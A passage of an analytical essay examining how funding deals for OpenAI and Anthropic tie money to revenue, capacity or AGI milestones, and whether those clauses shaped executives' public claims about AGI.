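In press coverage, Amazon's April 2026 deal with Anthropic looked much like Google's. Amazon paid $5 billion immediately, and ITPro described a further $20 billion as tied to "certain commercial milestones". Most readers would have assumed that Anthropic had to meet those milestones.

Amazon is the company that has to meet the milestones. According to Amazon, the $20 billion is a facility that becomes available to Anthropic in stages, as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of computing capacity. None of it is available at the start, and Anthropic decides whether to draw on it. In return, Amazon receives notes that can convert into shares, or ordinary shares after a listing. The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic lists or goes through a similar event.

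This arrangement requires no judgement about Anthropic's models, so Anthropic can't obtain the funding sooner by exaggerating what Claude can do. Amazon supplies the capacity that Anthropic has agreed to buy and also provides money that can help pay for it. The two companies could disagree about whether Amazon had delivered what it promised, and outsiders would have trouble following the dispute because Anthropic blacked out the units of capacity.

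This deal does include a technical standard, but it applies to the partner's hardware. Amazon reports that its cloud contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI include obligations about how well its chips perform. Amazon doesn't describe the tests or what happens if the chips fail them. Each developer therefore has an interest, and perhaps a say, in a technical judgement about its investor's product, and may have reasons to call the chips better or worse than they are.

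The public record is also unclear on how much Anthropic has drawn. LiFO put Amazon's total investment at $18 billion by the end of July, $5 billion more than Amazon had reported in the spring. The difference could be a first draw on the facility, or Amazon's use of a separate option to join later funding rounds. In October, Daily Sabah gave the total as at least $13 billion, with up to $20 billion still to come.

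### Broadcom, Microsoft and the question of a licence

Broadcom's $42 billion agreement with Anthropic is larger than either of these facilities. An Anthropic subsidiary leases computing equipment from Broadcom and owes it fees every quarter. Broadcom accepts notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. Rijo found that Broadcom never pays out any of the $42 billion in cash, so the trigger is rent falling due.

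The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. A billion dollars of rent left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. The rate rises to 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and at that rate the same debt would reach about $1.9 billion. Like a milestone, a breach therefore changes the financing terms, but it makes them worse for the borrower.

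Microsoft invested $5 billion in Anthropic in 2025, according to GeekWire, and Anthropic has committed $44.9 billion to Microsoft's cloud. None of the five financing agreements is with Microsoft or Nvidia, which has also invested in Anthropic. Either their investments have no later instalments that depend on milestones, or Anthropic did not have to file the terms.

Rijo's list of the attachments includes no licence to Anthropic's models like the one Microsoft has for OpenAI's. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude to their cloud customers, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains, and they keep a cut. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic has 85 cents left from each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. The partner fees appear to be commissions on sales that the partners bring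 in, unlike the revenue share that OpenAI pays Microsoft. Nothing published suggests that the fees begin or end at a milestone.

Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), describes the holders of its non-voting shares as "primarily strategic business partners". The partners' financial interest is therefore mostly that of ordinary shareholders, along with the money they make by selling Anthropic computing power. As far as the documents show, they don't own a right that would end if Claude became too capable.

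### Chip makers that pay by the gigawatt

Nvidia and its rival AMD both announced deals with OpenAI in which the supplier's contribution would depend on how much computing capacity OpenAI deployed. Nvidia was to invest money, and AMD was to give OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. The industry expresses the size of a data centre in gigawatts of power, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. This kind of milestone leaves less room for argument than a claim about intelligence, because both companies can count how many chips are running.

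Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI changed before it took full effect. Particle.news' *OpenAI Secures $110 Billion From Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank* describes that figure as non-binding. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion instead, alongside about three gigawatts of capacity for running models and two for training them. IFR (2026), a financial news service, reported that OpenAI committed to buying more Nvidia chips as part of the deal. The Standard reported that Nvidia, like SoftBank, planned to pay in three instalments during the year. It is unclear whether an instalment could be delayed if the capacity was late.

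AMD's warrants, as first announced, give OpenAI a financial interest in its supplier. OpenAI gains if AMD's share price rises, and it could help raise that price by saying publicly that AMD's chips are good for training frontier models. A customer choosing between chips might reasonably want to know about the warrants before relying on OpenAI's opinion.

### From capability to revenue and capacity

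| Deal | What the money depends on | Kind of milestone | Who establishes it | What is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon–OpenAI, $35 billion (2026) | A listing or a "Mandatory Funding Event"; Amazon could pay early, and did | Listing: commercial. Event: unknown, reportedly AGI | OpenAI, by notice to Amazon | The definition of the event, and what could suspend payment |
| SoftBank–OpenAI (2025) | OpenAI's restructuring | Legal | OpenAI, if Microsoft and state officials allowed it | Little about the milestone itself |
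| Nvidia–OpenAI, $30 billion (2026) | Three instalments, alongside chip purchases | Commercial (capacity), if any | Unclear | Any conditions on the instalments |
| AMD–OpenAI, warrants (2025) | AMD chips that OpenAI deploys | Commercial (capacity) | Both companies can measure it | Unclear |
| Google–Anthropic, $30 billion (2026) | Anthropic's revenue | Commercial | Probably Anthropic's accounts | The targets |
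| Amazon–Anthropic, $20 billion (2026) | Capacity that Amazon delivers | Commercial (capacity) | Amazon delivers, and Anthropic chooses whether to draw | The units of capacity |
| Broadcom–Anthropic, $42 billion (2026) | Rent due on leased equipment | Commercial | The lease | Some prices |

Only one row of the table might contain a technical milestone, and Amazon paid that money without waiting for the milestone. The contrast with Microsoft's 2019 contract is large, but it is weak evidence of a general trend, because Microsoft's is the only confirmed capability trigger and most of the other investors had no such clause to abandon. One important relationship moved away from AGI, while newer and larger deals were built around revenue and capacity from the start.

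There are practical reasons for this. Most of the money pays for data centres, which are built in stages, so it makes sense to provide the funding in stages too. An investor with $30 billion at stake usually prefers a number that an accountant or engineer can check. Microsoft and OpenAI also spent years renegotiating the meaning and effect of AGI, which probably discouraged others from copying them.

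Revenue still depends partly on what people believe about a model. If a developer overstates its model's abilities and businesses sign up as a result, the sales count towards a target like Google's until those customers leave. Overstatement affects a revenue target more slowly and weakly than an AGI trigger, because customers have to believe the claim and pay before it counts.

The table also over-represents companies that have to publish their contracts. Amazon disclosed its OpenAI letter because it is a listed company, and Google's revenue targets came to light only because Anthropic wanted to go public. OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027, according to Hindustan Times. Its prospectus would be the best chance to learn whether any of its other investors hold rights that depend on what its models can do.

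## Which way does each kind of trigger push a developer's claims?

A developer usually gains by declaring a capability milestone early. Under an ending trigger, the declaration frees the developer from obligations to its partner, and under a funding trigger, it brings in money. The partner's interest varies more, depending on which rights it would lose and whether it still wants to invest. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that, for Microsoft and OpenAI, a threshold "reshapes the incentives for both organisations" even when the technical reality stays the same.

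### What an early declaration was worth to OpenAI

Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue until the expert panel verified AGI. If OpenAI's revenue is $30 billion a year and all of it counts towards the share, OpenAI pays Microsoft $6 billion a year. Declaring AGI one year earlier would then save OpenAI $6 billion, and declaring it four years earlier would save $24 billion, provided the panel agrees.

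The assumed revenue is already out of date, because OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that pace, each year would have been worth $8 billion.

The $6 billion also leaves out Microsoft's payments to OpenAI, which were 20% of what Microsoft earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. It is unclear from the companies' posts whether verification would have ended those payments too. If it would have, and Microsoft was selling $10 billion of these models a year, OpenAI would have given up $2 billion to save $6 billion. Microsoft would also have lost less than $6 billion, because it owned about 27% of OpenAI. If every dollar OpenAI kept added a dollar to its value, Microsoft would have recovered about $1.6 billion through its shares.

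OpenAI could not be sure that the panel would agree. If it put the chance at one in four, the expected saving would fall from $6 billion to $1.5 billion, and a rejected declaration would embarrass OpenAI and lose it some trust. It should declare only if it values that harm at less than $2 billion, because a 75% chance of losing $2 billion cancels out a 25% chance of gaining $6 billion.

Microsoft had a reason to deny that OpenAI had reached AGI, but no reason to disparage OpenAI's models in general, because it resold them and owned a large part of the company. It benefited most from describing the models as excellent but just short of AGI. OpenAI also had a reason to hesitate to declare AGI, because doing so would have helped a competitor. A declaration would have lifted the limits on how much computing power Microsoft could use to build its own AGI with OpenAI's technology.

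Under the April 2026 terms, declaring AGI saves OpenAI no money, because the payments no longer depend on AGI. They stop in 2030, or sooner if OpenAI reaches the reported cap by earning $190 billion. At a steady $30 billion a year, reaching the cap would take more than six years, so the payments would end in 2030 instead. If OpenAI meets its revenue targets, it will probably reach the cap in 2028, according to MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Information.

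The Information estimated that the new deal would save OpenAI $97 billion, because a fifth of its revenue could have come to $135 billion through 2030 if it hit its long-term goals. That estimate ignores the AGI clause. If the panel had verified AGI in 2028, just as the payments reached $38 billion, the old terms would have cost OpenAI about the same as the new ones. If Microsoft thought verification by 2028 was likely, it would therefore have expected to give up much less than $97 billion.

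### A hypothetical $35 billion for AGI

The Mandatory Funding Event in Amazon's letter to OpenAI is still secret. Suppose for illustration that it was AGI, and that OpenAI had declared it before Amazon bought the shares. OpenAI would have received $35 billion but issued Amazon 50,895,254 new shares in return. Its gain per share would have been the fixed price, about $688, minus what the share was worth.

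| Value of an OpenAI share | Value of the shares Amazon gets | OpenAI's gain from forcing the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | $20.4 billion | $14.6 billion |
| $688 | $35 billion | None, apart from getting the cash quickly |
| $1,000 | $50.9 billion | A loss of $15.9 billion |

OpenAI's shares rose after the deal, so it would have done better to sell them to somebody else. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* gives the company's valuation as $852 billion in March 2026 and $1.25 trillion in November, which would put a share at very roughly $1,000.

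The developer's incentive also depends on how other investors react. If they believed a declaration of AGI, OpenAI's shares would presumably rise far above $688, and the trigger would give Amazon a bargain. If they didn't, the price would hardly move, and Amazon might have to overpay. The developer therefore gains most from a declaration that its partner must honour but few others believe. The partner would then regret its commitment and have strong reason to dispute the declaration in court.

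A developer that is running out of cash is a partial exception, because getting $35 billion within five business days could be worth much more to it than the shares if nobody else would pay in time. If a contract uses the market price on the day instead of a fixed price, the developer gains only speed and certainty.

Amazon's letter also made it much riskier for an executive to declare a milestone knowing that OpenAI hadn't met it than to sincerely take a flattering view of an unclear definition. The letter caps what either company can owe the other at the part of the $35 billion that Amazon had not yet paid, but the cap doesn't apply to intentional fraud or wilful misconduct. OpenAI's chief executive or chief financial officer also had to certify that the assurances OpenAI had given Amazon were still accurate.

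### Vagueness and the threat to declare

If a contract names a test and a score, both companies can see when a model passes, but a vague definition lets the developer choose when to claim success. Fortune reported that OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI before October 2025, and that this power looked like possible leverage over Microsoft. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, based on one high-performing model. However, press reports also said the 2023 profit test needed Microsoft's approval. If so, the threat of an early declaration was much weaker than it looked.

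The leverage can be worth something even if the developer never uses it. Suppose Microsoft expects $6 billion a year for four more years and OpenAI's best model is plainly not AGI. A declaration of AGI would fail under a precise test, so threatening one would achieve nothing. But if the definition is vague, a declaration might have a one-in-five chance of surviving a dispute. Microsoft would expect to lose $4.8 billion, and it should be willing to give up nearly that much in other terms to remove the threat.

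If the model is AGI by any sensible standard, a precise test would make the $24 billion saving almost certain, while a vague definition might give OpenAI only a 60% chance of it, worth an expected $14.4 billion. Vagueness therefore helps a developer that is far from the milestone and hurts one that has reached it. Companies write these definitions years in advance, when the developer is still far from the milestone and benefits from vagueness.

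A threat to declare AGI works only if the partner thinks the developer might carry it out. A developer that wants to keep this leverage therefore gains by suggesting that AGI is close. Calling AGI distant weakens the threat, and the developer can no longer use it after declaring AGI. *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a Reuters column from early 2026, argued that the vague terms and huge sums made a contractual dispute almost inevitable. That April, OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from the payment terms, which is consistent with both thinking a dispute would cost more than a settlement.

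### How much an interested developer can credibly say

People who know that a developer stands to gain from its claims will discount them, but they can still learn something. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) model an informed party, here the developer, who sends a message to someone who then makes a decision that affects them both. Sending any message is free, and nobody can check it. In this model, the sender can credibly report only which of several bands the truth lies in, not its exact value.

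In a simple example, models are scored from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and the developer always wants investors to treat its model as 10 points better than it is. If investors believed the exact scores it reported, the developer would add 10 to each one. Investors would learn to subtract 10, the developer would add more, and eventually investors could learn nothing from exact scores.

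The most informative messages that investors can believe are "below 30" and "above 30". Investors who hear "below 30" assume a score of about 15, and those who hear "above 30" assume about 65. A developer whose model scores exactly 30 would like them to assume 40, which is 25 points from either guess, so it has no preference between the two messages. A developer with a weaker model prefers to say "below 30", and one with a stronger model prefers to say "above 30", so investors can believe both.

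A developer with a smaller conflict of interest can credibly give more detail. If it wants to exaggerate by only 2 points, it can use five bands that are 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36 points wide, from the bottom of the scale to the top. The bands widen because the developer always wants to exaggerate upwards. If AI developers are in a similar position, people learn least about the strongest models, where a milestone such as AGI would lie. A developer that wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more can't credibly say anything.

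A partner with an ending trigger learns even less from a declaration. Nearly every dollar that OpenAI saved on the revenue share was a dollar that Microsoft lost. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) explain that when two parties' interests are directly opposed, the listener learns nothing from claims the speaker can make freely. Microsoft therefore had no reason to change its mind about a model just because OpenAI called it AGI, and a declaration could settle very little without an outside check.

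*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places claims that a party can make freely, whether or not they are true, at one extreme, and claims that a party can withhold but can't falsify at the other. Most real situations lie between the two. A developer's score on a public test is fairly close to the second extreme, because other people can run the test. A claim to have built AGI is close to the first, at least while the contract's definition of AGI is secret.

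### Cliffs and slopes

*Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) studies contracts in which one party can falsify the outcome, but only at a cost. If the contract has to remove every reason to falsify, the best payment stays flat while outcomes are poor. It then rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of outcome, so a small lie earns the liar very little.

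A milestone payment depends entirely on crossing one threshold, so a developer just short of it can gain a lot by exaggerating. In the invented example of Calder and Brightwater, Calder gets its next instalment when a model completes 80% of an agreed set of engineering tasks. Suppose the instalment is worth $2 billion to Calder, net of the shares it hands over, and each percentage point of exaggeration costs it $100 million in extra work, legal risk and lost trust. Calder then gains by exaggerating if its model completes more than 60% but less than 80% of the tasks. If Brightwater instead paid the $2 billion evenly across the 80 points, each extra point would earn Calder only $25 million, and it would lose money by exaggerating.

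A drawback of the even payment is that Brightwater pays for progress that may never lead to a useful product. Lacker and Weinberg also found that the best contract overall may allow some falsification. A partner might reasonably accept slightly exaggerated reports from a developer if the terms needed to prevent them would make the deal worse in other ways.

OpenAI's revenue-share payments rise gradually with sales, roughly as Lacker and Weinberg recommend. OpenAI would save 20 cents for every dollar of sales it left out, so concealing sales makes sense only if doing so costs less than that. The AGI clause added a threshold at which payoffs would change abruptly, and the April 2026 terms removed it.

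### When nobody can specify the research

Partners also worry about where their money goes. Lerner and Malmendier (2010), in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, studied drug companies that pay biotechnology firms to do research. The drug company wants a particular drug, but the firm's scientists may prefer to spend the money on work that builds their academic reputation or on products their firm would own outright.

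If the two companies can name the drug candidate in advance, the contract can list the experiments, which mostly solves the problem. If they can't, the best contract in Lerner and Malmendier's model lets the funder leave at any time and take broad rights to the project. The risk of losing those rights keeps the scientists on the agreed work, while the termination payments discourage the funder from leaving just to get the technology.

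Lerner and Malmendier tested this on 580 biotechnology agreements. Contracts that combined these termination and property rights were more common when the partners had no specific drug candidate. This link was stronger among the research firms that were shortest of money and not statistically significant among those with plenty of cash, but the difference between the two groups wasn't significant either.

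Nobody can list the experiments that lead to AGI, so on this theory Microsoft should have had the right to leave and take OpenAI's technology with it. The 2019 clause did almost the opposite by letting OpenAI's board end Microsoft's rights to the most valuable result, which OpenAI would keep. That gave OpenAI a reason to shift effort from the products it had to license to the one it would own alone, the diversion that drug companies fear. The October 2025 terms removed much of this incentive by extending Microsoft's licence to models built after AGI.

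Lerner and Malmendier assume that many research firms compete for few funders, so the funder can dictate terms. This seems to describe OpenAI in 2019, when, by Nadella's account, nobody else would fund it. Microsoft still accepted a poor clause, which the Reuters column suggests was probably an easy concession at the time. That is plausible, since AGI must have seemed remote. By 2025 other companies were eager to fund OpenAI, yet the contract moved towards the terms that the theory recommends for a powerful funder. A better explanation of the change may be that AGI no longer seemed remote, so Microsoft cared more about losing it.

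### Other influences on what developers claim

Contracts with partners may not be the largest influence on what a developer says. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in 2025 explicitly to fund AGI research. A developer that depends on funding rounds like this gains from sounding close to AGI, whatever its partner contracts contain.

Gains in valuation can be large enough to outweigh the AGI clause. When Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion, OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. A statement that raised this valuation by 1.2% would have added $6 billion, as much as OpenAI would save by not paying the revenue share for a year. The comparison is rough, because a higher valuation makes shareholders richer on paper while the revenue share takes cash from the company. Still, even a developer with no capability trigger would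 have a strong reason to exaggerate.

Investors also check the claims when they can. The $20 billion gap in OpenAI's annualised revenue surfaced in less than two weeks. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported the higher figure on 29 September, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'*, was covering the discrepancy by 9 October. At a 20% share, the gap would be worth $4 billion a year to Microsoft. Company accounts made a correction possible, but there are no equivalent accounts for checking a claim about AGI.

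Customers want the strongest model, so they reward a developer for impressive claims. But they also find out fairly quickly whether a model can do their work, and many can switch to a competitor if it can't. A developer therefore risks losing business if it exaggerates how well its model writes software or answers customers' questions. Customers are a much weaker check on claims about AGI, because few would test such a claim or care much about the label if the product worked.

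Recruiting probably pushes a developer's claims upwards, since many researchers want to work where they expect the next breakthrough. But new hires soon learn how good the models are, and a company that told its staff one thing and an expert panel another would risk leaks.

Regulators give developers the clearest reason to play down their models, because a company that announces AGI can expect inspections and new rules. Safety concerns can also delay payments. SmartAsset reports that Altman cited concerns about the safety of increasingly capable systems when he postponed OpenAI's listing. If Amazon had not already paid OpenAI the $35 billion, the delay could have held up the payment for months.

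Concern for reputation restrains some claims more than others. A developer that invents a test score risks getting caught when other people run the test, but it can defend a declaration of AGI under a vague definition for years. The need to return to the same few companies for money and computing power may do more to restrain claims that an ending trigger has been met. OpenAI and Microsoft wrote or rewrote their agreement five times in seven years, and OpenAI needed Microsoft's data centres throughout. A declaration that Microsoft regarded as a trick would have saved OpenAI some money, but it would have made every later negotiation harder, including those with Amazon, Google and Nvidia.

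## Has a contract changed what a developer said about its models?

The clearest sign of the Microsoft contract in OpenAI's public statements is a footnote to *Three Observations*, an essay Sam Altman published on his blog in February 2025. Altman wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. In the footnote, attached to "AGI", he said he did not mean to "alter or interpret the definitions and processes that define our relationship with Microsoft". He admitted that the footnote seemed silly, but said he wanted to pre-empt journalists who would otherwise write something silly.

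Altman plainly had the contract in mind when he used the word "AGI", so his disclaimer is good evidence that the clause affected how he wrote about it. It is much weaker evidence that the clause affected what he claimed, because he kept the claim and only said it was separate from the contract. A month earlier, in *Reflections*, he had made a bolder claim without a disclaimer, that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it".

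Altman's next long essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, came out in June 2025, while the two companies were renegotiating. It is mostly about "superintelligence" and mentions AGI once. The contract may explain this, since it tied commercial rights to AGI. But Altman had already written in January that OpenAI was turning its attention to superintelligence, and if he thinks AGI is nearly solved, he has an ordinary reason to talk about what comes next.

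Most of the other evidence concerns things that OpenAI did not say.

### The paper on five levels

OpenAI shared a five-level scale of AI progress with Bloomberg in July 2024, according to enlightenedspectator, a Substack newsletter that lists OpenAI's changing definitions of AGI. The levels, from lowest to highest, are chatbots, "reasoners", agents that can take actions, innovators that can help with invention, and AI that can do the work of an organisation. Fortune (2024) reported that executives had told employees that OpenAI was at the first level and about to reach the second, where a system solves basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools.

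OpenAI researchers had a draft of a paper, *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities*, in September 2024, but OpenAI didn't publish it. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, summarised a later WIRED report that people at OpenAI had debated whether a paper on measuring AI progress could complicate the company's ability to declare AGI. WIRED's sources named Microsoft as a reason to hold the paper back. OpenAI denied this, and another explanation was that the paper fell short technically.

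The worry makes sense under the contract, because OpenAI could gain from a loose definition of AGI, and Microsoft's lawyers could have quoted a published scale against it. If OpenAI had published detailed requirements for each level and, a year later, declared AGI because it had built a very good agent, Microsoft could have replied that OpenAI itself placed agents at the third of five levels.

If Microsoft was the reason, a developer withheld a document about how to measure its own models because of a milestone right, which is close to the harm that critics of these rights fear. But the evidence is what unnamed people told one magazine about an internal discussion, and the company disputes it. Both explanations could be true. A paper with weak passages is easier to withhold when publishing it carries a commercial risk, and the people who made the decision may not know how much each reason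 mattered.

It is also unclear how much the public lost. The press had already reported the outline of the scale, and Altman kept discussing it openly. In a January 2025 interview with Bloomberg, reported in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he said that each of the five levels would count as AGI to some people, and that he hoped the levels would give "more specific grounding on where we are". He would be unlikely to do this if OpenAI were trying to keep the scale from Microsoft. Outsiders probably did not get the details they needed to check OpenAI's claims, such as how to decide which level a given model has reached.

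Google DeepMind is a rough comparison to OpenAI. Its researchers published their own AGI scale, which runs from "emerging" to "superhuman", and Fortune noted that they put no system above the first level. DeepMind belongs to Google, so it had no outside partner whose licence would end at AGI, and it could publish a strict scale without weakening its position in any negotiation. This single case fits the suspicion about OpenAI, though the two companies differ in many other ways.

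### The coding agent

By mid-2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure and needed Microsoft's consent. According to Landymore's summary of a Wall Street Journal report for the news site Futurism, relations were so bad that OpenAI was considering an antitrust suit against Microsoft, its largest investor. Windows Central, citing The Information, reported that during the dispute OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent that was better than an advanced human programmer. The Journal reported, in OODA Loop's summary, that Altman and other executives believed they were close to being able to declare that their tools had reached AGI.

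A coding agent would have been a weak basis for a declaration. Programming is only one occupation, so the agent would have fallen well short of the 2019 definition, and OpenAI would still have had to pass the profit test reported for 2023. Executives who seriously considered a declaration on these grounds must have been thinking about the contract at least as much as the technology. If the report is right, it is the best evidence that people at a developer were willing to let a milestone right influence a claim about a model.

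OpenAI did not make the claim, though, and the companies settled in October 2025. The report relied on unnamed people and came out in the middle of a negotiation, when both sides had motives to talk. OpenAI had more leverage if Microsoft believed its threat, and anyone who sided with Microsoft could make OpenAI look reckless by describing the plan. Windows Central pointed out that Microsoft could have sued for bad faith but might have spent years in court.

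The report is decent evidence that some people at OpenAI saw the definition of AGI as a bargaining tool. It does little to show that anyone misdescribed a model to the public, because companies discuss many legal options that they never use. In their only comment, a joint statement quoted by OODA Loop, the companies said that talks were continuing and that they were optimistic.

### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

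Elon Musk accused OpenAI of the opposite, keeping quiet about an AGI that it already had. He sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, six months before he filed the lawsuit that went to trial. Musk (2024) argued in his *Complaint* that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, was AGI and so "expressly outside the scope" of Microsoft's exclusive licence. He asked the court to rule that it was, and to rule similarly on Q*, an unreleased OpenAI system that he knew about from press reports.

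Much of Musk's evidence was exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam for US lawyers and in the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school. It had also scored 77% on an advanced sommelier exam. Musk quoted Microsoft researchers, who had written that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

None of this goes far towards meeting the contract's definition. Passing a bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's job, let alone most jobs. The researchers' word "incomplete" also weakens Musk's case about as much as "early version" supports it. The Decoder noted at the time that other tests, such as the GAIA benchmark, had shown reasoning to be GPT-4's weakness. It also pointed out that Musk introduced the claim with "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things their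 client believes but can't vouch for first-hand.

Musk apparently did not know about the profit test either, which the press reported only ten months later. If that report is right, GPT-4 would not have counted as AGI until it could earn the required sum, even if it outperformed every lawyer and sommelier in the country.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called Musk's allegations fictitious, extraordinary and contrived. Musk had founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and would have benefited if Microsoft had lost its licence, while OpenAI was defending its main source of money. No court ever ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI.

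Musk attributed OpenAI's silence to its new board. Most of the previous directors had left in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman and then took him back. Musk argued that the new directors lacked the expertise to recognise AGI and, given Microsoft's interests, had "every reason to delay" finding it, so AGI would always be a day away. The clause gave OpenAI the opposite financial incentive, so his explanation holds only if Microsoft's influence over the board outweighed OpenAI's own interest. He inferred this largely from who the new directors were, so the motive is possible but has little evidence behind it.

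Microsoft stood to lose its rights to any model that OpenAI's board called AGI, yet the paper Musk quoted, by Microsoft's own researchers, came close to calling GPT-4 AGI. Either nobody at Microsoft was thinking about the clause in 2023, or nobody cared enough to tone the paper down. The contract may have changed what people said later, but it does not seem to have restrained Microsoft's researchers then.

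### Microsoft's doubts

In early 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the self-declaration of AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark-hacking", according to The Decoder, which also quotes his complaint about "AGI hype". The Journal reported that he doubted anyone could reach the benchmark at all. Microsoft also reportedly did not believe that AGI would arrive before 2030.

Microsoft was pushing hard to remove the clause and, according to Goldman, had considered walking away from the deal. The clause should not have troubled Microsoft if it was sure that AGI would come only after its reported access to OpenAI's technology ran out in 2030. It could still have objected if it feared a declaration of AGI, whether or not OpenAI had built it.

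Nadella's scepticism served Microsoft's interests, but those interests may not have caused it. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. If so, Microsoft's disbelief predates any serious financial reason for it. The Wall Street Journal, as retold by Windows Central, gives a slightly different account, in which some executives disliked the clause but accepted it because Microsoft was behind in AI. Both accounts appeared in 2025, when Microsoft had reason to portray the clause as an outdated term that nobody had taken seriously.

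Many people with no stake in the contract agreed with Nadella. Goldman quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who both called AGI "overhyped" in the summer of 2025. An honest sceptic and an interested party would have said much the same thing, so we can't tell from Nadella's remarks which he was.

In a Forbes profile in February 2026, Altman reportedly claimed that OpenAI had "basically built AGI, or very close to it", and Nadella answered that he didn't think they were "anywhere close". A few days later Altman said he had meant it spiritually, not literally. The quotations may not be exact, because they come from *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella Debate AGI Progress and OpenAI Microsoft Relationship*, a summary of a newsletter's summary of the profile. Nadella's answer suited Microsoft, because OpenAI's payments to it still depended on AGI at the time.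 Now that they don't, a remark from him would be more informative.

### The statements and the contract dates

Altman's statements about how close AGI is have varied for years. In November 2023, the day before the board dismissed him, he told an Asia-Pacific summit that he had recently been "in the room" as OpenAI pushed back the frontier of discovery. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) noted that eight months later the company's latest product was a new version of ChatGPT. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and two weeks later he denied rumours that it had already built it, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*. After the October 2025 deal he suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central. In New Delhi in February 2026 he said that it felt "pretty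 close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026).

The most explicit claim came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on 3 September 2026, when the company released GPT-6 Astra. He told reporters at a briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes his closing line in its title.

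Altman had taken a different position in a podcast interview that was due out two days earlier, according to Sources' *Trailer*. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". He said that it was "sort of" here, or close, and that declaring it would have no significance. The last claim would have been wrong under the terms in force before April 2026.

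| Date | What they said about AGI | Source | Contract at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI will license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft | Willison | OpenAI's board decides what is AGI |
| February 2023 | Altman: AI "generally smarter than humans" | enlightenedspectator | New contract a month old, with a reported profit test |
| July 2024 | OpenAI executives to staff: at the first level of five | Fortune | Profit test |
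| Early January 2025 | Altman: a "very sloppy term"; OpenAI knows how to build it | PYMNTS; Altman | Profit test |
| 20 January 2025 | Altman: OpenAI has not built it | Nolan | Profit test |
| February 2025 | Altman: systems "start to point to AGI", with a footnote on Microsoft | Altman | Profit test |
| Early 2025 | Nadella: "nonsensical benchmark-hacking" | The Decoder | Profit test |
| Summer 2025 | Altman: "not a super-useful term" | Goldman | Profit test, in renegotiation |
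| Autumn 2025 | Altman and Nadella: no shared definition or timeline | The Decoder | Expert panel verifies |
| Early February 2026 | Altman: "basically built"; Nadella: not close | *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella Debate AGI Progress and OpenAI Microsoft Relationship* | Expert panel verifies |
| Later in February 2026 | Altman: "pretty close at this point" | Tech Newsday | Expert panel verifies |
| Start of September 2026 | Altman: an "irrelevant marketing term" | Information Age | Payments no longer depend on AGI |
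| 3 September 2026 | Brockman: believes OpenAI has reached AGI | Axios | Payments no longer depend on AGI |

Brockman made the boldest claim about AGI of any OpenAI leader when a declaration could no longer reduce OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, and after Amazon had finished paying its $35 billion. If OpenAI's financial reason to declare AGI early had driven what its leaders said, their boldest claims should have come before April 2026 and faded afterwards. OpenAI also did not declare AGI between late February and late April, when its interest in doing so was strongest.

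Altman's shifts in tone about AGI do not follow the contract either. Within two weeks in January 2025, he went from saying he knew how to build AGI to playing down rumours, while the terms stayed the same. The October 2025 deal made little visible difference to how he talked about AGI.

The dates fit somewhat better with the view that the clause made OpenAI's leaders careful about the term "AGI". While it was in force, Microsoft could have treated a stray remark as a declaration, or quoted it later in a dispute. This would explain the footnote, and perhaps why Altman took back "basically built AGI" so quickly. It would also explain why Brockman could tell reporters his belief without mentioning Microsoft. If this is right, the contract made OpenAI's public claims about AGI more cautious, the opposite of what its payoffs would suggest. The footnote supports this reading well, but the rest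 of the evidence is suggestive at best.

### Other explanations for the timing

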